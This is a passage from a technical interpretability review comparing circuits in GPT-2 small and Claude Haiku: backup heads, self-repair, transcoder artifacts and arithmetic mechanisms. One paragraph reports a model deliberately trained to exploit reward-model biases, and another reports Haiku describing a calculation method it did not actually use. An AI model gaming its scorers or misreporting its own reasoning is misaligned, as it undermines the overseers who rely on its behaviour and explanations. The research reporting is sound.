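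Prompt-independent connections between features don't easily avoid the difficulty. Many of them are accidental by-products of packing many features into few dimensions, and the natural way to discard the accidental ones is to keep only pairs of features that are often active together. This filter would also discard suppressive connections, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time.

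Suppression is also hard to read in a graph when it does appear. Pruning uses the absolute size of edges, so a feature that strongly opposes the answer ranks as highly as one that strongly supports it. The "Austin" feature survives pruning for this reason, and a reader who ignores the signs of the edges could mistake it for part of the path to the answer.

### Whether heads and features share a motif

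On the published evidence, copy suppression in GPT-2 small and the late features in Haiku have the same function but work differently. Both lower the logit of a token that the model already favours. In GPT-2 small, the attention head L10H7 finds that token by attending to its earlier occurrence. The Haiku features are in MLP layers, and the token they suppress has no earlier occurrence.

Haiku may still have copy-suppression heads, because an ordinary graph would not show their contributions separately. Each edge sums over all heads. Suppose that on "All's fair in love and" several copying heads contribute +5 to the edge from the first "love" to the "love" logit and a suppressing head contributes −2. The graph would show a single edge of +3, which looks like weaker copying. The method also freezes attention, so the graph would not show that the suppressing head attended to "love" because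 the model was already predicting it.

GPT-2 small also has MLP components that lower logits. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues describes how Goodfire retraced the year-comparison circuit with cross-layer transcoders, using a prompt about a war that began in 1711 and ended in "17" followed by two missing digits. One feature, active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, lowers the logits of numbers below 11 and raises those of larger ones. It suppresses implausible answers rather than the model's top answer, so it isn't a confidence reduction feature, but it shows that cross-layer transcoders reveal suppression by MLP features in the small model too. Much of the apparent contrast between heads in GPT-2 and features in Haiku therefore probably comes from the methods, since Wang and colleagues traced heads and the first Haiku graphs traced MLP features.

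The "can't answer" circuit also differs from the GPT-2 findings because of training. GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, so its training gave it no occasion to learn to decline by default. Haiku itself guesses when the prompt isn't formatted as a conversation, and a larger model trained the way GPT-2 was would presumably guess too. GPT-2 may already have had the general arrangement of a default that specific evidence switches off, since GPT-2 small's name movers copy either name unless the S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated one. But those heads act on attention, whereas the features for known entities inhibit other features, so this too is a match in function at most.

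Two experiments would separate the remaining possibilities. One is to train transcoders on GPT-2 small and look in its last layers for features that fire just before a token and lower its logit. The other is to run "All's fair in love and" through Haiku using Kamath and colleagues' attention-tracing method. In a copy-suppression head, "say love" features in the query would match strongly with "love" features in the key, and the head would contribute negatively to the edge that carries "love" forward. The Haiku examples that Kamath and colleagues published include no such head, but they chose those examples to explain how the model reaches its answers, and a head that opposes the answer would be easy to miss.

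## Parallel routes, shortcuts and backup heads

GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the indirect object's name to the output, although one could do the job. Haiku also tends to reach an answer through several chains of features. Such extra components can take three forms. Parallel routes contribute at the same time, often by different means. Duplicates do the same job at the same time, so the model needs only one of them. A backup does little until another component is damaged, then takes over its job.

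Ablation gives a different result for each arrangement. Suppose that two components, A and B, produce the right answer's whole lead over its closest rival, and that this lead is 4 logits (all numbers invented):

| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel routes: A adds 2 and B adds 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Duplicates: A or B alone is enough for the full 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
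| Backup: A adds 4, and B adds 3 only when A is missing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In the backup row, A supplies the entire lead, but removing it lowers the lead by only 1 logit, so a researcher who relied on that ablation would credit A with a quarter of its contribution. When two components are duplicates, removing either one alone makes it look useless.

Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test with duplicates like these in mind, though they doubt that training would produce perfect ones. But two heads that behave differently on ordinary text may well do the same thing on one narrow task.

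### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads that now wrote the name directly to the output. They called the eight with the largest direct effect "backup name movers."

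In the intact model, four of these eight heads already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended mostly to the first "John" and copied that, and one seemed to copy the subject of a clause. The label "backup" therefore mainly describes what the heads do after the ablation.

Copy suppression explains part of the recovery. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", head L10H7, which McDougall and colleagues studied, suppresses it less, so the logit of "Mary" falls less than it otherwise would.

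Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend too heavily on any one part. If dropout were the cause, backups would be specific to models trained with it and might be absent from later ones. The team also asked whether such compensation occurs in other tasks.

### The hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind built to the Chinchilla design and trained without dropout. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with every other component held constant. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when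 researchers replace the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and let all later layers respond.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The total effect should be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of their input. In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to raise the answer's logit by more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

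They also found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer is ablated. Together with compensation from later attention layers, this restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. At that rate, ablating an attention layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6. Attention did much of the compensating after ablations in earlier layers, but MLP layers did almost all of it after ablations at layer 23 of 32.

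McGrath and colleagues' results show that a model can compensate for ablated layers without having trained with dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to GPT-2's backup heads. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident and so favors models that can tolerate the loss, but they did not test this. Because they ablated whole layers, their results don't identify which heads compensate or whether the same heads do so on different prompts.

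### How much self-repair occurs and what causes it

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families and as large as Llama-7B. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In the backup row above, the logit changes by −1 and A's direct effect by −4, so self-repair is 3.

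Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but on average it was incomplete, so removing the head still lowered the logit. The amount also varied widely between tokens, and after losing the same head, the model might recover almost nothing on one token and do better than before on another. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as "late heads recover 70%", fits the data. Their results suggest that the hydra effect's 70% is an average for whole layers on factual prompts, not a general rate.

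Some of this repair involves no component taking over. In Pythia models, nothing comes after the last attention layer except the rescaling of the residual stream before it becomes logits, because the final MLP layer runs alongside the heads. Yet heads in that layer showed self-repair too. The cause is the denominator through which entropy neurons act, here called S, which grows with the stream's length. A head that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes it longer, so removing the head shrinks S to S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

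Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the correct token's logit is 20, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.40 and the second is −0.51. The logit drops by only 0.11, although no other head or neuron has changed. (Of these numbers, only the ratio of 1.02 comes from Rushing and Nanda, who use it to show how little rescaling is needed.)

Rushing and Nanda tested one Pythia head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the final LayerNorm scale S shrank on 91% of those tokens. When they set the output to zero, S shrank on all of them, so the amount of self-repair observed depends on the ablation method. Across models, the rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat that figure as a rough indication because individual ratios are often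 extreme and they had to cap them between 0 and 100%.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" traces another part of self-repair to individual neurons that normally oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1, a self-repair of 0.7. The paper calls this anti-erasure, and a few neurons often account for much of it. For the head tested in Llama-7B, the most important of the last layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the important neurons vary from prompt to prompt. For one Pythia head, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

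Genuine backup behaviour remains, but Rushing and Nanda explain it differently from Wang and colleagues. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers copying names on general text without any ablation. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the ordinary name movers receive in IOI sentences, the backups copied the name too. This suggests that both groups are name movers and that the earlier group usually copies the name first, leaving nothing for the later group to copy.

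Rushing and Nanda call the broader idea iterative inference, in which each layer adjusts a draft of the answer to reduce the remaining error. In support, they found heads that have less effect when their own output is added to their input, as if that output marked the task as done. They also list evidence against the idea. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, though Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a chain too elaborate for several layers to repeat.

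More recent work has found later layers partly undoing earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution on average partly opposed the previous layer's, with a similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The next layer's correction also grew and shrank with the strength of the contribution.

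If later components would partly reverse a layer's contribution, ablating that layer also removes the reversal, so the loss looks smaller than the direct effect. Part of the self-repair that researchers measure in these models is therefore probably ordinary correction that stops when there is nothing left to correct.

Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. They used the same measurement throughout, so the difference comes from the models. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, since the pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. They suggest that dropout may be the cause, because both GPT-2 and Phi-3 apply it after their attention and MLP layers. If so, dropout prevented a form of correction that developed in most of the other model families, which is a different role from the one Wang and colleagues proposed.

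### Self-repair in Haiku

An attribution graph can't show a dormant backup head, because it contains only what was active in one ordinary run. Head loadings can't show one reliably, because each loading is multiplied by the head's attention from one position to the other. If a backup head attended elsewhere during the run, its loading is near zero, however well it could copy the word. To see it, a researcher would have to disable part of the model, record the new attention patterns and trace the new run. The first Haiku interventions could not reveal backup heads either, because they kept every attention pattern fixed.

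The closest thing to a test in Haiku is the "Aunt Sally" experiment, in which Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

Freezing the other heads made the intervention stronger, so on balance those heads had been shifting their attention in ways that restored the answer. If they had merely passed the damage on, freezing them would have made the intervention weaker. Kamath and colleagues hypothesize that this is the hydra effect and leave the details to future work.

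The experiment doesn't show whether the compensating heads were silent in the intact run. Kamath and colleagues steered heads that already carried "Sally" in that run, and steering enough of them eliminated the answer. If Haiku also has silent backup heads, they were too weak to supply "Sally" alone. Silent heads aren't needed to explain the result if the active heads can carry more of the information when necessary. Even with the other attention patterns frozen, the researchers had to steer a sizeable group, so several heads evidently contribute at once.

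This result is hard to reconcile with Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads in smaller models aren't self-repaired. Haiku may have more heads that can take over, or the "Aunt Sally" heads, which match by meaning as well as by word, may be easier to replace than heads that match exact words. The methods also differ, since Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time and measured only its direct effect on the output. A single prompt isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations. For now, self-repair in Haiku functions like the self-repair found in small models, but Kamath and colleagues haven't published which heads take over.

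### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Attribution graphs are much better at showing routes that are active at the same time. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku could infer that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both in the Haiku case studies. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin" features. Alongside this two-step route, "Dallas" features have direct positive edges to "Austin" features.

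The biologist Uri Alon calls this pattern a coherent feedforward loop, in which one element affects another both directly and through an intermediate, and both effects have the same sign. The pattern also occurs later in the graph, where the "Texas" features raise the "Austin" logit both directly and through the "say Austin" features.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely intact. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

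The researchers then swapped the intermediate step. They took the features that represent California from a version of the prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although those that aren't US states needed stronger injections.

Lindsey and colleagues say that parallel mechanisms are the rule, and that almost every prompt they investigated had several pathways. When Haiku answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one route depends on features for Jordan himself, and another starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. These routes, like Haiku's two pathways for addition, are parallel in the strict sense because they supply different information, whereas the three name movers in GPT-2 small are closer to duplicates. The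 general claim is based on prompts with readable graphs, but it's hard to see why other prompts would have fewer pathways.

A route can affect a model's answer more than its share of an attribution graph suggests. Anthropic had trained one model to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers, including a bias towards putting chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, this model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the scoring biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for recipes in general. But steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The weak route may have been enough to decide between closely matched answers, or the steering may have done more than remove the route, since pushing a feature below zero opposes whatever it normally promotes.

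The Dallas result also appeared in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model. Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint review that Gemma activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features when given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", with shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. Gemma and Haiku come from different developers, so having both routes isn't unique to Haiku or to models of its size.

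### Shortcuts that the transcoder may create

The shortcut in either model might still be an artifact of the method. A CLT feature can write to every later layer, so a single feature may reproduce what the model computes in two steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, demonstrates this on a toy model whose mechanism is known exactly.

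The toy model takes four inputs, each true or false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the calculation takes two layers. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways a pair can differ, and one neuron in the second layer fires when both pairs differ. Without the second-layer neuron, the model cannot produce the answer.

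They then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, and four of these each recognised one combination of inputs for which the answer is true. The features wrote the intermediate results into the first layer's output and the final answer directly into the second's. The resulting graph would show separate one-step routes from the inputs to the intermediate results and to the answer, so a reader would conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the intermediate results. Ordinary transcoders, trained on the same model one per layer, recovered the second step.

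The training objective favors one early feature that covers several steps over a separate feature for each step. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors concatenated into one. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a combined length of 4. Ignoring the function that flattens large penalties, the single feature therefore incurs half the penalty.

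Evidence from real language models points the same way but is less conclusive. The CLT trained on GPT-2 small had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all of the CLT's contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, whereas the per-layer transcoders' contribution grew steadily with depth.

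The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence, where a list of verbs ends in "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With per-layer transcoders, the prediction came from two groups of features, one that promotes forms of "sell" and another that continues lists of present-tense verbs. The second group also responded to lists unrelated to the licence, and steering it made the model write "selling". The CLT had no counterpart to these features and showed mostly direct connections from the earliest layers, as if the model had memorised the text. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which explanation is right, since the model may use a lookup and the intermediate step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

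For the Dallas graph, the objection casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the two-step route. The bias it describes would remove intermediate steps, yet the Haiku graph contains a "Texas" step. The swap experiment also supports that step by changing the real model's output, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important kind of validation. If the CLT has absorbed part of the two-step route, "Texas" may contribute more than the graph shows.

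The interventions provide little evidence about the direct edges. Suppressing the "Dallas" features affects both routes, so the result would be much the same with or without a shortcut. In the California swap, the "Dallas" features were not suppressed, so any shortcut could still push towards "Austin". But Haiku answered "Sacramento", so any shortcut can't be strong enough to overcome the injected features, and it may be weak or absent.

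Suppressing the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their normal strength is also a flawed test. If the CLT has wrongly assigned part of the "Austin" signal to a "Dallas" feature, suppressing that feature subtracts the signal from the real model even if the model doesn't produce it that way. Checks on intermediate features have a similar problem, because the interventions can reproduce the graph's direct effects by construction. A better test would avoid transcoder features and use path patching, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" everywhere except in the input to the Texas step.

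Gemma's shortcut may be better evidence. The library behind many of the open-model graphs first supported Gemma with per-layer transcoders. If the Dallas graph was made with them, its shortcut can't come from features that write to many layers. Checking which transcoders were used, and repeating the graph with both per-layer and cross-layer ones, would take little work compared with any experiment on Haiku.

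### How much of the spread a model needs

An edge between two features can be genuine and still depend on dozens of heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, asked how far a model could reduce this spread without becoming worse at predicting text. They took pretrained models and added a gate to every attention connection between two positions, which opens with a probability that depends on the match between query and key:

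P(gate open from i to j) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here σ turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas softmax leaves every connection slightly open. The models were then trained further to use as few open gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss within a limit.

The loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 nats in GPT-2 small using 0.22% of its attention connections, and from 2.25 to about 2.29 nats in OLMo-7B using 0.44%. A rise of 0.02 nats means that the model gives the right next token about 2% less probability on average.

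The sparse models also had smaller circuits. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer when copying a string of letters, while the sparse version needed 9, most of which showed a clean induction pattern. Across this and other tasks, including IOI and a harder version of it for OLMo, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components.

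Draye and colleagues also trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 and computed ten attribution graphs. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions than the other version to account for 90% of an average edge's effect. They did not repeat this for OLMo-7B because training a CLT on it would have cost too much.

These results suggest that GPT-2 small could predict ordinary text about as well without most of the spread of work across its heads. Training did not favor concentrating the work in a few heads, so many ended up doing overlapping jobs. The same may be true of the heads that Kamath and colleagues had to steer in Haiku, since OLMo-7B could also do without most of its attention connections. The spread may still help on rare kinds of text that barely affect the average loss. GPT-2's training sequences here were only 64 tokens long,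 so the result is also weak evidence about long documents.

Sparse training changes the weights, so a sparse model's circuit isn't necessarily a simplified version of the original's. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect from "large" to "small" in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. In those five, the "opposite" features acted mainly on the keys. Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the Haiku antonym result, but in Haiku the "opposite" features that Kamath and colleagues suppressed were in the queries. GPT-2 and Haiku may select the word differently, or sparse training may have introduced a new way to do it. Only the same analysis on the original GPT-2 could separate these possibilities, and that is difficult with more than forty heads.

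## Comparing and adding numbers

Most of the GPT-2 motifs covered so far depend on attention heads, which ordinary attribution graphs don't show separately. Arithmetic is a fairer test of these graphs because MLP layers do most of the computation. Researchers have also traced one arithmetic circuit in GPT-2 small with three different methods, so the methods can be compared directly.

### Predicting a war's end year

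GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested this on 10,000 sentences with varied start years and nouns, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". Their score was the total probability the model gave to years after the start year, minus the total it gave to the start year and earlier years. The score can range from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small got 81.7%. Its probabilities jump just past the start year and fall 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because the model has learned how long such events usually last.

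To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a second set of sentences in which every start year ended in "01". Given this input, a component that normally favours years after 32 favours years after 01, so patching it shifts probability towards impossible end years. The last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from zero) had the largest effects. MLP layers can't read other positions, so seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last token to the "32" and bring its information to the last token.

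These heads copy much as the name movers do. When Hanna and colleagues converted the heads' outputs to logits, the start year's own digits scored higher than any other token in the vocabulary. But "32" is not the answer to this prompt. The heads deliver a number that the MLP layers then work on, and those layers differ in what they do with it:

| MLP layer | End years it raises | Performance lost without its direct path to the output | Performance lost without its paths through later MLP layers |
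|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | mostly the start year itself | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | years after the start year | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly. It raises the scores of roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which limits how long the predicted war can last.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real start year only to the circuit and fed "01" sentences to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the original. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave impossible years more probability than possible ones.

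They then looked inside MLP layer 10 by drawing a heatmap for each neuron, with a row for every start year and a column for every possible end year. Each cell is a product:

cell(start, end) = a(start) × w(end)

Here a is the neuron's activation on that start year, and w is the fixed amount by which the neuron raises or lowers the logit of that end year, so every row is a multiple of the same list of weights. A neuron can boost large numbers relative to small ones more strongly after some start years than after others, but it can't move the cutoff from 32 to 60, so no single neuron computes greater-than. The ten most important neurons in the layer together produce a rough version of it, and adding more sharpens the cutoff.

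GPT-2 small uses much the same circuit on other tasks. On "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", where YY stands for any two digits, the year circuit alone recovered 88.9% of the model's performance. On an increasing list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP layer and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. The model also uses the circuit on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. Given a war that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model still predicts digits greater than YY, and it does the same for years BC. On "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could solve, the model uses other components and repeats YY.

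Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. They could not rule out that the MLP layers work as a lookup table that maps each start year to a memorised set of later years.

### Retracing the circuit with transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, traced the task again with ordinary transcoders. They found a familiar route, in which head 1 of layer 9 carries the start year forward and activates features in layer 10. Across 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, they examined the layer 10 features whose activation varied most. These features fire on start years in certain ranges and raise the logits of the years that follow.

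A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. The advantage disappeared with the 24th feature, which raised all end years about equally and made the predictions much worse. So even a sparse description that works well can include units that aren't part of the mechanism.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) retraced the mechanism with a CLT instead. The CLT had 49,152 features for each of the twelve layers, or 589,824 in total, with an average of 79 active per token. Its reported token accuracy is 59%, apparently meaning how often the replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token. The researchers computed an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten most likely answers.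 They then ran the prompt with every other start year and drew the same kind of heatmap as in 2023.

Some of the features they selected look like parts of a greater-than circuit, while others don't:

| Feature | Start years that activate it on this prompt | End years it raises |
|---|---|---|
| large numbers | nearly all | above about 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| narrow range | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
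| single year | 11 | around 11 |
| small numbers | below 27 | the same low range |
| odd-even | odd years | even years |

The large-number feature was the strongest contributor to the answer "18". It raises "62" even when the war began in 1790, so it doesn't compare numbers by itself. But in ordinary text, it fires before the later dates in a passage, including one in Roman numerals. The odd-even feature fires most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", and Goodfire reads it as a general signal for opposites. The task doesn't require an even answer after an odd start year.

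A feature that ignores the start year can still contribute to a comparison when others correct it. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| Feature | Active when the start year is | "05" | "20" | "50" | "80" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large numbers | any year | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| narrow | near 11 | −1 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| narrow | near 60 | −1 | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| **Total for 11** | | −3 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
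| **Total for 60** | | −3 | −2 | −2 | +5 |

Each total is positive for possible end years and negative for impossible ones, although no single feature implements the rule. The ten neurons studied in 2023 worked the same way, but the CLT's units are more specialised.

### Why the two accounts of GPT-2 differ

Goodfire's researchers found the explanation from the CLT less clean than the one from 2023. They suspect they picked up some distractors by selecting features on a single prompt. Details of the two studies suggest further reasons, two of which are unrelated to transcoders.

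The 2023 study measured a neuron's importance by giving it a start year of "01" and recording what changed. This test would have missed any neuron that favours large numbers regardless of the input, because a neuron equally active on 1701 and 1711 would change nothing. Dunefsky and colleagues chose features by how much their activation varied with the start year, which would also exclude such features. Goodfire ranked features by their contribution to the most likely answers, a measure that includes constant contributions.

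The 2023 test would have missed the odd-even feature for a different reason. Hanna and colleagues scored the total probability above and below the start year, and a feature that moves probability from "21" to "20" barely changes that score when both years are later than the start year. GPT-2 small may therefore have had odd-even neurons that the 2023 study missed.

The narrow features are more likely to be an artifact of the method. A CLT has sixteen times as many features per layer as GPT-2 small has neurons, and a few narrow features for each start year can incur a lower sparsity penalty than many broad ones that are always partly active. This fits the joint review's explanation. Selecting features on one prompt didn't make them narrow, since the heatmaps covered all the start years. But averaging importance over many prompts, as in 2023, favours units that help on most prompts and hides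 narrow ones.

The contrast is also a little smaller than Goodfire's description suggests. Goodfire says the neurons in the 2023 study show clear greater-than behaviour, while Hanna and colleagues stress that no individual neuron does. The single-year feature looks like an entry in the lookup table that Hanna and colleagues couldn't rule out. But CLT training favours such features, so finding one is weak evidence that GPT-2 small itself memorises years one by one.

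### Adding 36 and 59 in Haiku

Greater-than involves one number from the prompt, and addition involves two. Anthropic's researchers traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found parallel routes, of the kind that they report on most prompts. One route estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| read a number | something near 57 | a number ending in 9 |
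| look up the pair | near 36 plus near 60 | ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The answer must match both the rough estimate and the final digit. The only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be several units off without causing an error. The graph also contains a third route of intermediate precision.

To label these features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for "the sum is near 92" produces a diagonal band, because pairs with similar sums lie along a diagonal. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 produces a grid of dots.

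The features in the middle row are the lookup-table features, and a short argument explains why the model needs something like them. Suppose a feature adds up what it receives from each number and fires if the total is positive. Write g(a, b) for that total. Since each number contributes separately,

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature can't detect a sum in one step. It adds an input from each number and fires when the total passes a threshold. If a feature for "the sum is 5" fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two problems together give it the same total input as the first two. A feature for a single pair of numbers doesn't have this problem, and a later feature can combine the pairs that share a sum. Neurons that apply a threshold to a sum of inputs have the same limitation, so the model must also use some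 intermediate step. The greater-than task doesn't need this step because its circuit reads only one variable number.

Interventions mostly supported the division into routes. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit route collapsed but the "near 92" features mostly survived. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The two routes evidently don't explain everything, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

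Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had reached the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt, so Haiku's explanation didn't match its calculation.

### Addition in journal citations

The "6 plus 9" features are also active in text with no plus sign. In one astronomical table, a measurement begins at minute 6 and earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. In a citation that begins "Polymer, 36, 837", the year of publication should come next. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and a "6 plus 9" feature gives the last digit.

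Lindsey and colleagues found five recognisable features from the simple addition graphs in the graph for this citation. Other features represented when the journal was founded, with one group for years around 1960 and another for years ending in 0. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" features had a weak direct effect on the prediction, but the indirect effect through later sum features was strong enough to change it. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 plus 9 ending in 8.

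Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9. But other features detect that the expression continues, and together with the sum features they activate a path that leads the model to output 27.

GPT-2 small and Haiku each reuse an arithmetic circuit on prompts beyond those where researchers first found it. Haiku's reuse appears more selective, since the published examples require the addition, while GPT-2 small applies its greater-than circuit even to sentences that require the opposite. The examples don't establish how reliable Haiku is, because Lindsey and colleagues found them by looking for text where the feature was active and then explaining why. A fair comparison would require counting how often the feature fires where the sum is irrelevant. Researchers also don't know how Haiku recognises that a citation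 requires addition.

### Rules and helices in the same model

The idea that models add by combining partial rules came from work on neurons that predates the tracing of Haiku. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. Using activation patching on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", they found that a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations. Only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were needed for good performance.

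One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those results. Others fire when a number falls in a certain range or follows some pattern. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the rule. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way, and they call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". The classification shows that the neurons have readable patterns, but some matches may be loose because there were many possible rules and a fixed cutoff for overlap.

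Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something quite different in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3.1-8B. They propose that the models represent a number a by its position on a generalised helix, built from these quantities:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first component records size along a straight line. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps, like a clock face. The numbers 36 and 46 fall on the same point of the circle with T = 10, so that circle records the last digit. Adding 59 to 36 means moving 59 steps around each circle, which ends at 5 on the circle with T = 10 and at 95 on the circle with T = 100.
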